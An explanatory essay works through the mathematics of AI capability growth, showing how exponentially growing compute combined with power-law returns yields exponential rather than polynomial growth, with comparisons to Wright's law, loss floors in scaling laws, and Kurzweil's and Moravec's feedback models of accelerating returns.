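# Whether exponential inputs with power-law returns give exponential or polynomial growth in AI capability

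## The question and the growth curves it involves

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to fit an AI model to data. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and for more than a decade the developers of the largest models have increased it several-fold every year. Models improve with compute regularly enough that researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a model's error to its training compute, number of parameters and amount of training data. In most of these formulas, error falls only as a small power of compute.

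Inputs to AI grow exponentially, but capability follows a power law in those inputs, so each increase returns little. People who accept both facts still disagree about how capability will grow. Some expect progress to be slow, or "merely polynomial". Others think growth stays exponential but at a lower rate.

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and error falls as compute to the power −0.1 (a round number; the exponents that researchers have fitted vary). Halving the error then takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much compute. At fivefold a year, a developer reaches that in 4.3 years and halves the error again 4.3 years later. The yearly gains in percentage points shrink, with an error of 20 per cent falling to 17, then 14.5, then 12.3. These descriptions are all correct, and the dispute is largely over which of them to use as the measure of progress.

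### Five growth curves

Let y be the quantity that grows and t the time in years. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of time, t^p, and linear growth is the case p = 1. Exponential growth multiplies y by the same factor every year. In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially; the futurist Ray Kurzweil makes a claim of this sort about computing, which he calls accelerating returns. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with y itself, and the formula for y reaches infinity at a finite date, written t* below.

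| Curve | Formula | Growth rate at time t | Time from date T to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = bt | 1/t | T |
| Polynomial | y = at^p | p/t | T(2^(1/p) − 1) |
| Exponential | y = y₀e^(gt) | g | (ln 2)/g |
| Double exponential | y = y₀ exp(b(e^(ct) − 1)) | bc·e^(ct) | (1/c) ln(1 + (ln 2)/(b·e^(cT))) |
| Hyperbolic | y = A/(t* − t)^q | q/(t* − t) | (t* − T)(1 − 2^(−1/q)) |

The last column is the most useful for telling the curves apart. The polynomial entry comes from solving (T + d)^p = 2T^p for the delay d, which gives T + d = 2^(1/p)·T. The doubling time therefore grows in proportion to the time already elapsed. With p = 2, the next doubling takes 4.1 years from year 10 and 8.3 years from year 20. An exponential has the same doubling time at every date, so one cannot tell from its shape when it began. On a double exponential the doubling time keeps falling but never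 reaches zero, and y stays finite at every date. On the simplest hyperbola, with q = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the time left before t*.

The differences become very large within a decade. If each curve takes almost exactly one year to double for the first time, then after ten years linear growth has multiplied the starting quantity by 11, quadratic growth (p = 2) by 26 and exponential growth by 1,024. A double exponential that starts at one doubling a year, with a pace that rises smoothly, doubling every five years, goes through 21.6 doublings in that time and multiplies the quantity by about 3.3 million. The simple hyperbola reaches infinity after two years.

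No physical quantity becomes infinite. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that frictions usually lower growth rates well before the infinite point and bend the curve into an S. They also warn that people use "singularity" for any rapid takeoff, including exponential ones, though the term strictly applies only to hyperbolic growth.

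### Two kinds of returns

The curves above describe a quantity over time. Returns describe how output responds to input, regardless of time. Here, C is compute and y is output.

Under power-law returns, output y depends on compute C as y = aC^α, so each doubling of compute multiplies output by the same factor, 2^α. The scaling exponent α is the percentage gain in output from one per cent more compute. When α is below one, output grows by a smaller percentage than compute does. If y is an error, which falls as compute grows, the exponent is written with a minus sign. Under logarithmic returns, y = a + b·ln C, so each doubling of compute adds the same amount, b·ln 2.

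Logarithmic and power-law returns both rise steeply and then flatten when plotted against compute on linear axes, so they are hard to tell apart by eye. If only the compute axis is logarithmic, logarithmic returns form a straight line and a power law curves upward. If both axes are logarithmic, the power law forms a straight line with slope α and the logarithmic curve flattens. For growth over time, the test is to plot the logarithm of y against the date. Exponential growth then forms a straight line, polynomial growth flattens, and double exponential and hyperbolic growth steepen.

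Data from a narrow range of compute does little to distinguish a power law from a logarithm. For example, a power law with α = 0.1 and a logarithm can be chosen to agree at the start and again after a tenfold increase in compute, when both give 1.26 times the initial output. After a hundredfold increase, the power law gives 1.58 and the logarithm 1.52, a gap that measurement noise could easily hide. After a millionfold increase, they give 4.0 and 2.6, a gap large enough that it matters a good deal which curve is right.

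### The exponential inputs

Genewein and colleagues separate three of the reasons compute grows. Hardware price-performance, the computation a dollar buys, has risen about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Together, these roughly account for the fourfold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs. The third reason is algorithmic efficiency. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, mostly through many small, cumulative changes.

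Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The two are combined because tripling the efficiency of a developer's algorithms has much the same effect as tripling its hardware. The three factors give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade.

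When growth factors multiply, their growth rates add, because e^(g₁t) × e^(g₂t) = e^((g₁+g₂)t). In natural logarithms, the three yearly rates are 0.41, 0.92 and 1.10, which sum to 2.42, the logarithm of 11.25. In doublings a year, they are 0.58, 1.32 and 1.58, or about 3.5 together, which means a doubling every 3.4 months. The reciprocals of doubling times also add, though the doubling times do not. In *NOVA*, a mathematical model of discovery by AI systems, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) relate the combined doubling time τ to those of chip efficiency and the scale of deployment by 1/τ = 1/τ_chip + 1/τ_scale. Adding the three yearly increases as percentages (50, 150 and 200 per cent) would give 400 per cent, a fivefold rise, which is less than half the true factor of 11.25.

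The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to infer growth in spending from growth in compute. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, started from training compute that doubled every six months, which is 16-fold growth in two years. Moore's law, the doubling of chip efficiency about every two years, accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of eight must have come from spending, which almost tripled each year. Korinek then multiplied the fourfold yearly growth in compute by a 2.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms and also got tenfold growth a year.

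Newer figures for physical compute are somewhat higher. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49 times a year since 2023 and training costs 3.5 times a year, which together give 5.2, close to the total. A threefold annual gain from better algorithms would bring growth in effective compute to about 15-fold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at 2.5 times a year, and the largest training runs cannot keep outgrowing the supply of new chips indefinitely. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that exponential scaling also lasts only if revenue grows fast enough with compute to justify the expense, which it has so far.

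Exponential growth is a fair description of the trend in training compute, although the rate has changed at least once. Epoch AI tested this in 2024 by fitting several curves to training runs from 2010 to May of that year. For notable models in general, no alternative fit clearly better than a plain exponential with growth of about 4.1 times a year, although a hyperbola did better in 24 per cent of the resampled datasets. For frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest at their release, the hyperbola never fit best. An exponential whose growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2 times a year fit better, but the date and size of the slowdown depended on the choice of data.

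Algorithmic efficiency is by far the least certain of the three factors. The usual estimates are fairly close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, gives three, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, equivalent to gains of 2.8, 4 and 3 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a wider range of 2 to 6 times. Estimates from comparing individual models vary far more. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), they range from 2 to 400 times a year with a median around 10, but they are based on too little data to be reliable.

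Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates of algorithmic progress and gets about 2.5 times a year, but one of the four is only 1.09. That figure comes from retraining old architectures with and without later innovations, and it counts only the gains that do not depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments of this kind, in which most of the gain did depend on size. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, which is tiny by present standards, ten years of better algorithms could give as little as a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over the same period. An earlier estimate for the field put the ten-year gain at 22,000-fold.

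If new algorithms help mainly in large training runs, part of the third factor comes from the growth in compute and would shrink if compute stopped growing. Multiplying the factors may still describe the past well enough, but it is less reliable for predicting a future in which one factor slows, because the others may slow with it.

Companies need compute to run their models as well as to train them, and useful capacity for running models has also grown faster than hardware. Epoch AI estimated in a November 2026 *Data Insights* item that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

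### The range of answers

Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes for how capability could respond to this growth. If returns diminish so strongly that linear progress takes exponentially more effective compute, progress will be slow. If new capabilities instead grow in proportion to effective compute, they will grow exponentially. The first case is logarithmic returns, and the second is a power law with an exponent of one. Genewein and colleagues don't choose between them, and write that continued exponential scaling may bring "linear or exponential growth in frontier AI capabilities, or anything in-between".

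They lean slightly toward faster growth. Performance on many benchmarks has accelerated in recent years and then reached the top of the scale, which suggests to them that capability has lately grown faster than linearly in time. I would call this weak evidence on its own, but they also cite the record of scaling laws, which have predicted improvement well over limited ranges, with a fast phase and an eventual plateau.

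 A score that cannot pass 100 per cent must flatten in the end, whatever the system behind it does.

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) takes the slow-progress position. It fits a curve to results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy on the fitted curve levels off near 95 per cent, and at the upper end each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. Avestimehr and colleagues also assume diminishing returns but reach a quite different result. They suppose that the total compute needed to make D distinct discoveries rises as D^α, with α above one, so a larger α means poorer returns. If compute grows exponentially, the number of discoveries can then grow exponentially too, at compute's growth rate divided by α. They offer this as an illustration, with placeholder values for α. The two works also use different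 measures of progress, since accuracy has an upper limit and the number of discoveries need not have one.

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) emphasizes the supply of efficiency gains. It argues that the pace of progress depends on both the exponent and how quickly better hardware, algorithms and systems keep doubling efficiency, and that these doublings have no agreed rate comparable to Moore's law.

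All of these positions take the growth of inputs as given. If AI systems do a large part of AI research, they help to produce their own inputs, and growth can follow faster curves. Genewein and colleagues name hyperbolic growth as one possible result, an idea they trace to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. In Tadepalli's model, which holds physical compute and human staff fixed, growth depends on how much each doubling of cumulative research effort raises both AI's efficiency at research and the ceiling that the remaining human-only work places on research. If both more than double, growth is explosive. If the one that rises less exactly doubles, growth is exponential, and if it less than doubles, growth is slower than exponential.

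## What happens when exponential input meets power-law returns

Suppose for now that compute grows exponentially at a steady rate that AI does not affect, and that output is a power law in compute with a fixed exponent. Output then also grows exponentially, however small the exponent. People reach other answers partly because they think of an exponential "multiplied" by a power law, which could mean either of two operations with very different results.

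### Putting the exponential inside the power law

Let compute be C = C₀e^(gt), where g is its growth rate and t the time in years, and let output be Y = kC^α. Substituting the formula for C into the formula for Y gives

Y = k(C₀e^(gt))^α = kC₀^α · e^(αgt).

If compute after t years is C₀e^(gt) and output is kC^α, then output is kC₀^α e^(αgt), which grows exponentially at rate αg. Compute doubles every (ln 2)/g years and output every (ln 2)/(αg) years, so output's doubling time is compute's doubling time divided by α. If compute grows by a factor of G each year, output grows by a factor of G^α.

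If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months. With α = 0.5, output grows by a factor of 4^0.5 = 2 each year. With α = 0.05, a value from an early scaling law for language models, output grows by a factor of 4^0.05, or about 1.07, each year and doubles every ten years. Every quantity in the table starts at one, and the last column shows logarithmic returns, 1 + 0.05 ln C, for comparison.

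| Year | Compute | Output, α = 0.5 | Output, α = 0.05 | Output, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 1,024 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 1.05 million | 4 | 2.39 |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.07 billion | 8 | 3.08 |

Fourfold growth is slightly cautious, since it is the low end of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold for the yearly growth of frontier training compute. At sixfold, the ten-year doubling time falls to 7.7 years. The exponent matters more, since raising α from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the doubling time to five years even at fourfold growth.

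*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses α = 0.5 in an economic model of how long two rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. Gan assumes these values rather than estimating them.

Gan applies the power law to the pace of progress, while the formula above applies it to the level of output, but the long-run result is the same. If the pace grows as e^(αgt), the progress accumulated since the start is proportional to (e^(αgt) − 1)/(αg), and its growth rate approaches αg as the exponential term comes to dominate. Gan's full model accelerates more sharply because better AI also makes research more productive. Its capability index takes 15 of the 18 months of takeoff to get halfway. If growing compute were the only source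 of acceleration, it would take about 11.

Manufacturing has a much longer record of exponential input combined with power-law returns. Under Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft production, the cost of a unit falls as a power of cumulative production. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws agree if cumulative production grows exponentially. If it grows at rate r and the Wright exponent has size ω, cost falls at rate μ = ωr, which is αg in different notation.

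*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) checked this on 62 technologies. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured Wright exponents were close to the values that Sahal's formula predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) confirmed the relation on 51 technologies with a different statistical model. In its data for solar modules, cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 a year and the Wright exponent was 0.380. Their product, 0.121, equals the measured rate of decline in cost. Cumulative production therefore doubled about every 2.2 years, and cost halved about every 5.7 years. The cost of beer follows the same pattern but falls more slowly, by about 3.5 per cent a year.

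The fit is worse for wind turbines, where the formula predicts a decline of 0.025 a year and the measured figure is 0.038. Their cumulative production grew very unevenly, and the formula is exact only for steady growth.

These records show that diminishing returns and exponential improvement can coexist for decades, but they are less useful for working out what causes the improvement. When production grows smoothly, a law based on production and a law based on the date alone fit the data equally well, which Lafond and colleagues call observational equivalence. Likewise, steady exponential growth in some measure of AI capability would not prove that compute had caused it. Cost is also easier to work with than capability, because people agree on what it means for a cost to halve.

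### Multiplying an exponential by a power of time

Multiplying an exponential by a power law gives Y = e^(gt) · t^p. The growth rates of the two factors add, so Y grows at a rate of g + p/t, which tends to g as t increases.

With compute growing fourfold a year, g is ln 4, or 1.39. If p = 2, the product grows at a rate of 3.39 in year 1, 1.59 in year 10 and 1.41 in year 100. The polynomial factor always raises the growth rate above g, by an amount that shrinks toward zero. Such a product could describe the total work AI systems do if the number of running copies grew exponentially and the work per copy grew as t².

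Dividing by t^p gives a growth rate of g − p/t, which also tends to g, so neither operation can turn an exponential into a polynomial.

Confusing the product with the composition leads to enormous errors. Between year 1 and year 11, the product with p = 2 grows about 127-million-fold, while the composition with α = 0.05 only doubles. Composition is the correct model of diminishing returns to compute because compute is the input to the power law.

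### Why a slow exponential looks like a straight line

With α = 0.05 and a starting value of one, output after t years is 2^(t/10). The tangent to this curve at the start is 1 + 0.0693t. After five years the curve has reached 1.414 and the tangent 1.347, a difference of about 5 per cent. A straight line fitted to all five years stays within 1 per cent of the curve. Few measures of AI capability are precise enough to detect a difference that small, so an analyst with five years of data could reasonably report linear growth.

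The gap between the curve and the tangent does widen over time. The curve is 18 per cent higher after ten years, 68 per cent higher after twenty, and 2.6 times as high after thirty.

The tangent is also exactly what logarithmic returns would produce, which is why its values match the last column of the table. A logarithm is the limit of suitably rescaled power laws. To see this, write the power law as a series:

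C^α = e^(α ln C) = 1 + α ln C + (α ln C)²/2 + …

Subtracting one and dividing by α gives

(C^α − 1)/α = ln C + α(ln C)²/2 + …

As α goes to zero, every term after ln C vanishes. The rescaling is necessary because C^α alone would approach one and show no growth. Subtracting one measures output as a gain over its starting value, and dividing by α keeps the early gains the same size however small α gets.

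The approximation gets worse as α ln C grows, so a small α does not keep it accurate indefinitely. With α = 0.05 and a thousandfold increase in compute, α ln C is about 0.35. The gain under the power law is then about 20 per cent larger than under the logarithm, although the level of output differs by only 5 per cent. After a millionfold increase, the gain is 44 per cent larger. A power law with any fixed positive exponent eventually far exceeds the logarithm, but if the exponent is very small, this may take more compute than anyone will ever build.

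Under exact logarithmic returns, Y = a + b ln C, exponential compute gives

Y = a + b ln C₀ + bgt.

This is linear growth, with the same gain of bg every year. Fourfold annual growth in compute adds 1.39b a year. A faster exponential rate makes the line steeper, but it stays straight. For output to grow exponentially under logarithmic returns, ln C would have to grow exponentially, so compute would have to follow a double exponential.

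PC Gamer reported in February 2025 that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had observed that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. Taken literally, this rule implies that intelligence grows linearly when resources grow exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, behaves much like this. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, while training compute has grown fivefold a year. A linear rise in such a score does not establish how fast the underlying ability grows, because the score's designers choose its scale.

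### What does produce polynomial growth

These cases follow from a general rule that the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of compute times the local scaling exponent. The local scaling exponent is the scaling exponent at a given level of compute, and one can measure it even when returns do not follow a power law. A power law has the same local exponent at every level of compute, so exponential input gives exponential output.

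Now let output be a power of the logarithm of compute, Y = (ln C)^p. The local exponent is p/ln C, which falls as compute rises. Measuring compute in units of its starting level gives ln C = gt, so output is (gt)^p, which is polynomial growth of degree p with a growth rate of p/t. Simple logarithmic returns (p = 1) give linear growth, and p = 2 gives quadratic growth.

The claim that progress is "merely polynomial" requires more than a small exponent α, because a small constant α still gives exponential growth, only slower. For polynomial growth, α has to keep falling in inverse proportion to the logarithm of compute. With p = 1 and compute growing fourfold a year, it would have to fall from 0.14 after five years to 0.07 after ten and 0.04 after twenty.

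Output also grows polynomially when input does. If compute grows as t^m, a power law with exponent α makes output grow as t^(αm). *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* gives the example of a developer with a constant physical budget each year. Its cumulative compute grows linearly if efficiency never improves, but almost exponentially after the early years if efficiency keeps doubling.

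The paper models excess loss, the part of a model's error that more compute can still remove, as a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.063. If efficiency doubles every two years, 75 per cent of the initial excess remains after ten years and 60 per cent after twenty. Without any doublings, 86 per cent remains after ten years and 83 per cent after twenty. In the second decade, a developer with efficiency doublings therefore removes about a fifth of the remaining excess, while one without them removes only 4 per cent. Both face the same diminishing returns to compute, so the difference comes entirely from the input.

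If compute grows more slowly but still exponentially, output also keeps growing exponentially. Epoch AI notes that compute at OpenAI and Anthropic would grow more in line with overall chip production once they held a much larger share of the world total. If their compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do, α = 0.05 would give output growth of 4.7 per cent a year and a doubling time of about 15 years. Compute would grow polynomially only if chip production stopped growing exponentially. For example, if factories shipped the same computing power every year and none of it wore out, the stock would grow linearly.

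Growth can also be polynomial if outside input stops growing and AI contributes too little to its own improvement to sustain the growth rate. This result depends on the feedback equations in the next section.

### Cost as a function of quality

Probably the commonest confusion concerns the word "polynomial" itself. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) defines accuracy, a, as the reciprocal of a language model's loss, and derives from the early scaling law that the compute a model needs is C = ka^20. This is a polynomial, of a startlingly high degree, and a reader may conclude that AI improves polynomially. But the variable in the polynomial is accuracy, and the formula contains no time at all. Putting exponential compute into it and solving for accuracy gives

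a = (C₀/k)^(1/20) · e^(gt/20).

Accuracy grows exponentially, at one-twentieth the growth rate of compute. Each doubling of accuracy takes 2^20 (1,048,576) times as much compute, which a developer reaches in ten years if compute grows fourfold each year.

In this example, the compute needed per unit of accuracy, C/a = ka^19, rises 3.7-fold a year and about 524,000-fold in a decade. This can fairly be called terrible scaling relative to compute, even though accuracy grows exponentially over time. Forethought likewise finds AI's progress impressive over time but not relative to the resources it consumes. Developers may become unable or unwilling to pay for the growing amount of compute, which would lower g but leave α unchanged.

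Better algorithms lower the constant k threefold every year. Forethought correctly objects that this leaves the power of 20, and so the shape of the cost curve, unchanged, but over time the falling constant adds a second source of exponential growth. The growth rate of accuracy rises from (ln 4)/20 to (ln 4 + ln 3)/20, and the doubling time drops from ten years to 5.6.

The next table converts cost curves into growth over time, with compute growing exponentially in every row. Constant factors are left out.

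| Compute needed for quality a | Returns to compute | Quality over time |
|---|---|---|
| a^(1/α) | power law, C^α | exponential, e^(αgt) |
| e^(a^(1/p)) | power of a logarithm, (ln C)^p | polynomial, t^p |
| e^a | logarithmic, ln C | linear, t |

When input grows exponentially, quality also grows exponentially if the input needed is polynomial in quality. Quality grows polynomially only if the input needed rises faster than any polynomial in quality.

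### A loss that cannot reach zero

The formulas so far let error fall towards zero. Language models cannot achieve that. Their training loss measures how poorly they predict the next piece of text, and since text is partly unpredictable, even a perfect predictor would have some loss left. Researchers therefore add a floor, E, to the scaling law:

L = E + KC^(−κ).

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* derives this form from a law with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D: L = E + AN^(−α) + BD^(−β). Here α is the exponent for parameters alone. Training compute is roughly 6ND. When a developer divides a fixed compute budget between parameters and data to minimize L, the exponent for compute is κ = αβ/(α + β). This is smaller than either α or β because the budget has to cover growth in both parameters and data. If α and β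 were both 0.3, κ would be 0.15.

When compute grows exponentially, the reducible loss, L − E, shrinks exponentially at the rate κg, and its reciprocal, 1/(L − E), grows exponentially at the same rate. The reciprocal of the total loss, 1/L, instead levels off at 1/E.

If the loss has a floor of 1 and starts at 5, κ is 0.05, and compute grows fourfold a year, the reducible loss begins at 4 and halves every ten years, to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The total loss falls from 5 to 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25. Accuracy in Forethought's sense, 1/L, therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.33, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.8, and can never pass 1. It follows a logistic S-curve. 1/L grows almost exponentially while the loss is far above the floor. The curve is steepest when the loss is twice the floor, in year 20 here, and then flattens.

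The reducible loss halves every ten years both before and after year 20, so the flattening does not come from a change in the model. Progress appears to be running out when plotted as 1/L, but it is exponential when plotted as 1/(L − E). There is no mathematical reason to prefer either measure of capability. The floor E reflects how unpredictable the text is, and it need not limit what a system can do with its predictions.

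The compute needed to reach a target loss L is proportional to (L − E)^(−1/κ), so it grows without limit as L approaches the floor E. With κ = 0.063, halving the reducible loss takes about 60,000 times as much compute, which is about eight years of growth at fourfold per year.

Researchers also have to estimate the floor from data, and a modest error in the estimate changes the apparent shape of growth. In the example, 1/(L − E) doubles every decade with the true floor of 1. With an estimate of 1.1, it grows by factors of 2.05, 2.11, 2.25 and 2.67 in successive decades, which looks faster than exponential. With an estimate of 0.9, the factors are 1.95, 1.91, 1.83 and 1.71, which looks slower than exponential.

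## Kurzweil's equations with power-law returns put in

If better computers help people design the next ones, knowledge speeds up its own growth, and the arithmetic for compute that grows at a fixed rate is no longer enough to answer the question. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns rests on this feedback. His equations assume that computing speed always rises by the same percentage as knowledge, but one can replace that assumption with diminishing returns and solve them again.

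### The original model

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, describes the growth of computing with two quantities. V is the speed of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is "world knowledge" about how to design and build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). Knowledge and speed both grow exponentially, with a fixed doubling time.

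Kurzweil thought the data showed something faster. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. To explain the acceleration he added a third quantity, N, the resources that people spend on computation, which also grow exponentially:

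N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) · W

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N, which itself rises exponentially. If W starts at W₀, the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)],

a double exponential.

The 2001 essay prints a different solution, of the form (b^(ct))^(dt), and wrongly calls it a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula equals exp(Ct²), whose growth rate increases linearly with time. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) repeats the error. Kurzweil gives the correct form in his appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, titled *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005).

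The curve Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines is a true double exponential. The base-10 logarithm of calculations per second per $1,000 is 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11. Its growth rate doubles every 57 years, and its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000.

### Moravec's search for the threshold

Kurzweil calls the assumption V = c₁W conservative, because innovations tend to multiply computing speed rather than just add to it. The roboticist Hans Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) instead begins with V = e^W, so that each unit of knowledge added multiplies speed by the same factor. For example, a better algorithm might halve the work, and a better circuit might double the number of gates that fit in a given space.

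If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, then W = t and V = e^t. In this version, ordinary exponential progress in computing therefore requires no feedback. If computers produce all the new knowledge, then dW/dt = V and the solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises to zero. This growth is hyperbolic, with V becoming infinite at t = 0. Adding a steady human contribution, so that dW/dt = 1 + V, does not remove the singularity.

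Moravec considered V = e^W too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and more knowledge takes longer to search. He tried weaker versions, in which V is the exponential of the square root or the fourth root of W, and the singularity remained. It disappeared only at V = W, Kurzweil's assumption. It returned with V = W², which would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. With the steady human contribution, that version gives W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. He concluded that the threshold for a singularity lay between V = W and V = W², a range in which he had not expected a singularity.

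Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, later found the exact threshold for a singularity by solving dW/dt = W^φ for exponents slightly above one. Here φ is the feedback exponent, which measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds the growth of new knowledge. Starting from W = 1, the singularity comes at t = 1/(φ − 1), which is t = 1 for φ = 2, t = 10 for φ = 1.1 and t = 100 for φ = 1.01. It comes later as φ falls towards one, and disappears only when φ reaches one.

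The time W takes to grow from 1 to infinity is the integral of dW/f(W) over that range, where f(W) is the speed at which knowledge grows. The integral is finite for f(W) = W^φ whenever φ exceeds one. It is infinite for f(W) = W, and also for some functions that grow faster than W but more slowly than every higher power of W. One is f(W) = W(1 + ln W), which gives the double exponential W = exp(e^t − 1). If the logarithm is squared, so that f(W) = W(1 + (ln W)²), W again reaches infinity in finite time.

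Kurzweil prefers this borderline case to any exponent above one because, he argues in the 2005 appendix, infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He justifies the extra W ln W as a network effect. Each user of a network with n members gets a benefit proportional to log n, so the whole network is worth n log n. This gives him a second way to get a double exponential, besides the growth of N, and both require the feedback exponent to stay at or above one.

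### Diminishing returns in the feedback

Now let speed rise less than proportionally with knowledge, V = W^φ, with φ below one. If φ = 0.5, quadrupling knowledge only doubles the speed of computing. Collecting the constants into c, Kurzweil's second model becomes

dW/dt = cNW^φ.

Dividing both sides by W^φ puts everything that involves knowledge on the left:

W^(−φ) dW = cN dt.

Let R stand for c∫N dt, the resources spent since the start multiplied by the constant c. Integrating both sides then gives, for any φ except one,

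(W^(1−φ) − W₀^(1−φ))/(1 − φ) = R,

and therefore

W = [W₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)R]^(1/(1−φ)).

When φ = 1, the left side integrates to ln(W/W₀) instead, so W = W₀e^R.

If resources are constant, R = cNt. For φ below one, knowledge grows in the long run as t^(1/(1−φ)), which is linear for φ = 0, quadratic for φ = 0.5 and t^10 for φ = 0.9. At φ = 1, growth is exponential. For φ above one, the term (1 − φ)R is negative, so the bracket shrinks to zero at a finite date, when W becomes infinite.

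If resources grow as N₀e^(gt), then R = (cN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1). For φ below one, the early terms soon become negligible and W grows as e^(gt) raised to the power 1/(1 − φ), which is exponential growth at rate g/(1 − φ).

A quicker way to find this rate is to assume that knowledge eventually grows at a constant rate x. Its yearly increase, dW/dt, then also grows at rate x, while the right side of the equation, cNW^φ, grows at g + φx. Setting these two rates equal gives x = g/(1 − φ). At φ = 1 the condition becomes x = g + x, which has no finite solution if g is positive. The growth rate therefore never settles, which produces Kurzweil's double exponential.

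| Speed of computing | Knowledge, constant resources | Knowledge, resources growing as e^(gt) |
|---|---|---|
| V = ln W | roughly t ln t | roughly t·e^(gt) |
| V = W^φ, φ below 1 | polynomial, t^(1/(1−φ)) | exponential, rate g/(1 − φ) |
| V = W | exponential | double exponential |
| V = W^φ, φ above 1 | infinite at a finite date | infinite at an earlier date |

Diminishing returns reduce Kurzweil's double exponential to a plain exponential as long as resources grow exponentially. Growth becomes polynomial only once resources level off or grow polynomially.

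To illustrate the difference with numbers, suppose W₀ and cN₀ both equal one, and resources either stay constant or double every year.

| Year | φ = 0.5, constant N | φ = 0.5, N doubling | φ = 1, constant N | φ = 1, N doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 7.4 | 76 |
| 5 | 12 | 546 | 148 | 2.7 × 10^19 |
| 10 | 36 | 546,000 | 22,000 | about 10^641 |

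With φ = 0.5 and constant resources, W = (1 + t/2)², so knowledge grows quadratically. If resources double every year, knowledge triples in the first year, and its growth approaches fourfold a year because g/(1 − φ) is twice g. At that rate, computing speed, which is the square root of knowledge, doubles every year. Since resources also double, the yearly addition to knowledge quadruples, which keeps knowledge growing fourfold. The last column shows how much faster knowledge grows at φ = 1 with the same growth in resources.

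Suppose instead that resources double every year for ten years and then stay at their final level. With φ = 0.5, yearly growth in knowledge drops from fourfold to 2.9-fold in the first year after the change, to twofold in the second and to 1.2-fold by the tenth. Knowledge now grows quadratically, even though φ is unchanged. Sandberg points out that physical limits eventually make a change of this kind unavoidable, because the volume of space that anyone can reach grows no faster than t³. If resources grew as t³, knowledge would grow as t^8 with φ = 0.5.

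Knowledge grows faster than resources whenever φ lies between zero and one, even though each further unit of knowledge speeds progress by less than the last. This is because knowledge accumulates and continues to speed progress. For knowledge to grow more slowly than resources, φ must be negative, so that the same resources add less and less to W in absolute terms. Over time, W is proportional to cumulative resources raised to the power 1/(1 − φ), which corresponds to the scaling exponent α. An α of 0.05, like that of the early scaling law for language models, would correspond to φ = −19.

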